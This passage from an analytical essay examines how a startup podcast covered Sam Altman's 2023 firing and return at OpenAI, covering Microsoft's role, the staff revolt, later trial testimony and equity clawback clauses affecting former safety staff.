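The new company also needs a two-thirds vote of its non-employee directors to fire its chief executive, where the nonprofit's board needed only a simple majority, according to Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire*. The figure comes from an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. On a larger board, the rule lets a few loyal directors protect Altman. It would not have saved him in 2023, because the three outside directors would have had enough votes without Sutskever,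 who could not have voted as an employee. This is much as Calacanis and Madra had supposed.

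## Microsoft, the staff and Altman's return

Microsoft was OpenAI's most prominent investor but had no vote on who ran it. In the first This Week in Startups episode, one host called this "absolutely bonkers" for a company that had put in $10 billion and owned 49%. The $10 billion was probably only Microsoft's most recent deal, since its total investment was reportedly $13 billion. The 49% was only a claim on profits.

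Later in the hour they also remembered that Microsoft would get 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $10 billion, and that its total return could not exceed 100 times its investment. They took these terms as proof of Altman's skill as a negotiator. However, OpenAI set the limit separately for each investor, so Microsoft's may not have been 100 times.

Microsoft had one minute's notice of the firing. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account from just after Altman's return, the board did not notify other investors, and OpenAI's management team found out from the public announcement.

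Microsoft also competed with OpenAI. It was building an assistant called Copilot into Windows while OpenAI charged $20 a month for ChatGPT, and one host compared this to Microsoft owning 49% of the iPhone. A speaker who was probably Madra suggested that the two could coexist if Microsoft sold to large companies, whose technology chiefs it already knew, and OpenAI sold to startups and developers. He saw no similar way to divide the consumer market. Microsoft had lost the contest over web search to Google, badly wanted another chance, and had just dropped the Bing name from its chatbot in favour of Copilot.

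### Talent instead of a takeover

Near the end of the episode, the hosts said Google would gain most from Altman's dismissal, followed by Microsoft. They expected OpenAI to need more money and computing power soon, and thought Microsoft would get better terms from almost anyone than from Altman. Calacanis then offered what he called a conspiracy theory, in which somebody at OpenAI had betrayed Altman and Microsoft would use the "power vacuum" to buy the company.

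Someone, perhaps a caller, objected that Microsoft had struggled to get regulators to approve its purchase of a video game maker. The reply was that Microsoft could take the code, the staff and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and "then you don't have to buy the company". A caller said business customers could already get OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. One of the hosts thought Microsoft might demand the whole business of selling to those customers in return for its next investment.

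This was a good guess. Two days later Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman, along with the three senior researchers who had resigned. He was not taking any code, but Microsoft already had some access to OpenAI's technology and lacked the people. That access was a major subject of Nadella's testimony in May 2026, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026).

The hosts were less convincing about Microsoft's motives. Nadella said in court that he had wanted to stabilise OpenAI, asked the board for clarity, and prepared to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. He denied demanding Altman's return. His post announcing the new jobs, which The Deep View reproduced, also said that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to getting to know Shear. om.co's *Even After Freaky Friday, Microsoft is Still the AI King* observed that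 Nadella was part of every option: a research lab for Altman, jobs for anyone who wanted to leave, or support for a restored OpenAI.

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff gave Nadella a larger role, saying that Nadella had been in close contact with Altman and was "instrumental in his reinstatement and in choosing a new board". Musk was suing Microsoft for helping OpenAI to betray its charitable purpose, which gave Nadella good reason to play down his influence and Toberoff good reason to exaggerate it. But Nadella could have been decisive without demanding anything, because his job offer gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go together.

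A badly weakened OpenAI would also have hurt Microsoft, which had launched around ten products built on OpenAI's models at its Ignite conference that week. Early in the first episode, one of the hosts said the firing must be worrying for Microsoft for this reason. The later theory that Microsoft would benefit from the chaos didn't sufficiently account for this risk.

The settlement gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the new board, who can follow the directors' discussions but cannot block a decision. This would make another one-minute warning less likely, though directors can act without a meeting by signing a document.

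### The other business forecasts

Calacanis predicted that Altman and Brockman would announce a $10 billion investment from a country's sovereign wealth fund, first by the next day, then within 48 hours, then on Monday. By Monday they had jobs at Microsoft instead. He was right that investors would back Altman on a huge scale, but they did so through OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in 2026, according to AInauten's *The vibes are off at OpenAI*.

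Calacanis also underestimated the effect of losing Altman, because he valued him as a dealmaker and overlooked his influence over the staff. He thought Brockman would be a big loss because Brockman still wrote code and had posted about fixing a bug two days earlier. Altman, he said, would have been a "gigantic loss" two years before, but had already made the important deals, so his departure probably wouldn't affect the company in the short to medium term. Three days later, more than 90% of the staff were threatening to leave over Altman's departure.

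A caller who worked in AI asked whether the engineers would leave. The hosts thought many might, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements, AI researchers were reportedly getting offers of $10 million or more, and they tended to move in groups, as some had when they joined Musk's xAI. This was a better forecast, since dozens of staff had resigned by the end of Friday, besides Brockman and the three researchers, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. But there was no mass departure, and ten days after the firing, Platformer found the team at work "almost identical" to the one that had shown up on the morning of 17 November.

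The forecast about competitors is harder to judge. Calacanis and Madra first put OpenAI's lead at 12 to 18 months, then settled on 18. They said the firing would cut it to nine and that people at Google were "literally popping champagne". They had no measurements to support either number, and Altman was back before anyone could test the prediction. OpenAI did eventually lose much of its lead, though Altman's five-day absence can hardly account for that. Synopstream's summary of a later *All-In* episode describes a "Code Red" in which Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT because of competition from Anthropic, Google and xAI. The hosts saw the market moving from a near-monopoly towards one where different models were best at different tasks.

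### What the second episode added

The second episode opened with a recap of the weekend and its immediate effects. One of the show's key points was that employees on visas might be unable to leave OpenAI, because their right to stay in the United States depended on their jobs.

More employees may have signed the staff letter than would have quit, since signing was easy and resigning could have put some people's immigration status at risk. Microsoft's offer probably made the threat more believable for these employees, because a large, established company could sponsor foreign workers far more easily than a startup Altman had yet to found.

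A later chapter deals with startups that relied on OpenAI's models, and its title calls the crisis "a brutal momentum killer for OpenAI". The worry was reasonable, because many AI companies, probably including Madra's own, were building on OpenAI's software. If most of OpenAI's engineers had left, these companies would have depended on a service with hardly anyone to maintain it. Switching to a competitor's model would have meant testing and adjusting their products again. Altman's return removed the immediate danger but left them just as dependent on a single supplier.

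According to the This Week in Startups chapter list, the three men made predictions in the last ten minutes under the heading "Return of the King? Mass Exodus? Something else?" Altman returned about a day later. It is not clear from the episode's description which of them, if any, expected this.

### How the staff reversed the decision

The employees who signed the staff letter had a strong financial reason to want the old arrangement back, because the firing had put their share sale in doubt. In May 2024, This Week in Startups put the employees' combined stake at 20 to 30% of a company worth $80 billion to $90 billion. If that is roughly right, the stake was worth at least $16 billion, or an average of about $20 million per employee. The shares were surely spread very unevenly, but many people stood to lose a life-changing amount.

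Employees had a financial reason not to resign alone, since they could miss the sale. That changed as the signatures accumulated, because an employee who stayed while 700 colleagues moved to Microsoft would own part of an almost empty company. Each signature therefore made the next one easier. The best outcome for nearly everyone was that the threat would work and nobody would have to leave. These incentives don't rule out sincere loyalty to Altman, and the board had also given the staff no good reason to accept his removal.

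With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four directors, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote Sutskever after he changed sides. But if the 2016 bylaws still applied, the three could no longer act by unanimous written consent. Their credibility suffered more, because the man who had written the case against Altman had now signed a letter demanding that the directors resign. Wang reports that Sutskever also voted for Altman's return. Explaining his part in the affair at the 2026 trial, Sutskever said of OpenAI, "I didn't want it to be destroyed."

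Shear, whom the directors had chosen, was not much help to them either. He threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, and said he was "deeply pleased" when Altman came back.

Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but as interim chief executive she led the effort to reinstate him. On 4 June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's story. She said she had known at every point that she needed to provide stability and get the team working together again.

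Toner's testimony was less flattering. She said Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and did not realise that she was the one driving them.

The two descriptions are compatible, since Murati could criticise Altman's management and still think that firing him this way would wreck the company. The size of the staff revolt supports her fear. But her own campaign contributed to that revolt, so it is hard to say how close OpenAI would have come to collapse if she had publicly backed the board. She was the executive best placed to tell the staff that the complaints about Altman were serious. Toner's remark is fair in that respect, though the directors had made Murati's position very difficult by promoting her without a plan to explain why the job was vacant.

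### The show after Altman's return

This Week in Startups does not seem to have devoted an episode to Altman's reinstatement. The next entry in the show's episode list is a set of AI demonstrations with Madra on 27 November. Two days later Calacanis interviewed David Luan, a former OpenAI employee, but the notes for *Exploring AI's Pace of Evolution, AGI's Future, and Data Dominance* (2023) mention Luan's work there and not the crisis. Calacanis and Madra may have talked about Altman's return in passing, but the titles and notes do not include their views on it.

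The show posted *The Firiing of Sam Altman and the destruction of OpenAI equity value* (2023), a one-minute clip from the second episode, on 22 November. By then OpenAI had announced that Altman was coming back, and the value of OpenAI's equity was recovering. The show's newsletter, TWiST Ticker, soon relayed a report that the employees' share sale was on track again and should close in December (*OpenAI breakthrough model Q\*, Google updates Bard with access to YouTube content*).

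Wilhelm had been a guest on the show a week before the firing, to discuss company earnings. His employer at the time, TechCrunch, covered the crisis on its own podcast, Equity. An episode on 20 November went through the weekend's events. TechCrunch's *Will the OpenAI chaos boost open-source models?* (2023), released the next day, covered much the same ground as the startup chapter in E1852. It discussed how startups could reduce their "platform risk", the risk of depending on another company's technology, and whether they would turn to open-source models, which they could run themselves. Wilhelm may have hosted it, but the notes are unsigned, though written in the first person, and name only the two guests, Kyle Wiggers and Matthew Lynley.

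His first episode as co-host of This Week in Startups, on 21 May 2024, opened with another dispute about OpenAI's shares. Several people had recently left the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than humans. Their exit agreements reportedly let OpenAI take back their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they disparaged the company. During the recording, news broke that the actress Scarlett Johansson objected to a ChatGPT voice resembling hers. Fortune published *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024) two days later.

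A machine-written summary of the episode does not separate Wilhelm's views from Calacanis's. Between them, they said that such clauses were fairly common in the technology industry and often bound both sides, and that companies rarely took back vested shares except in cases of fraud or crime. They also recognised that the clause might silence people who had worked on safety.

That last concern deserves more weight than the reassurance that the power was rarely used. A former employee with millions of dollars in OpenAI shares might avoid criticizing the company because it could take the shares back, and the company would then never need to do so. Such silence was especially harmful at OpenAI because the directors who fired Altman had learned about problems with safety reviews largely from people who worked there.
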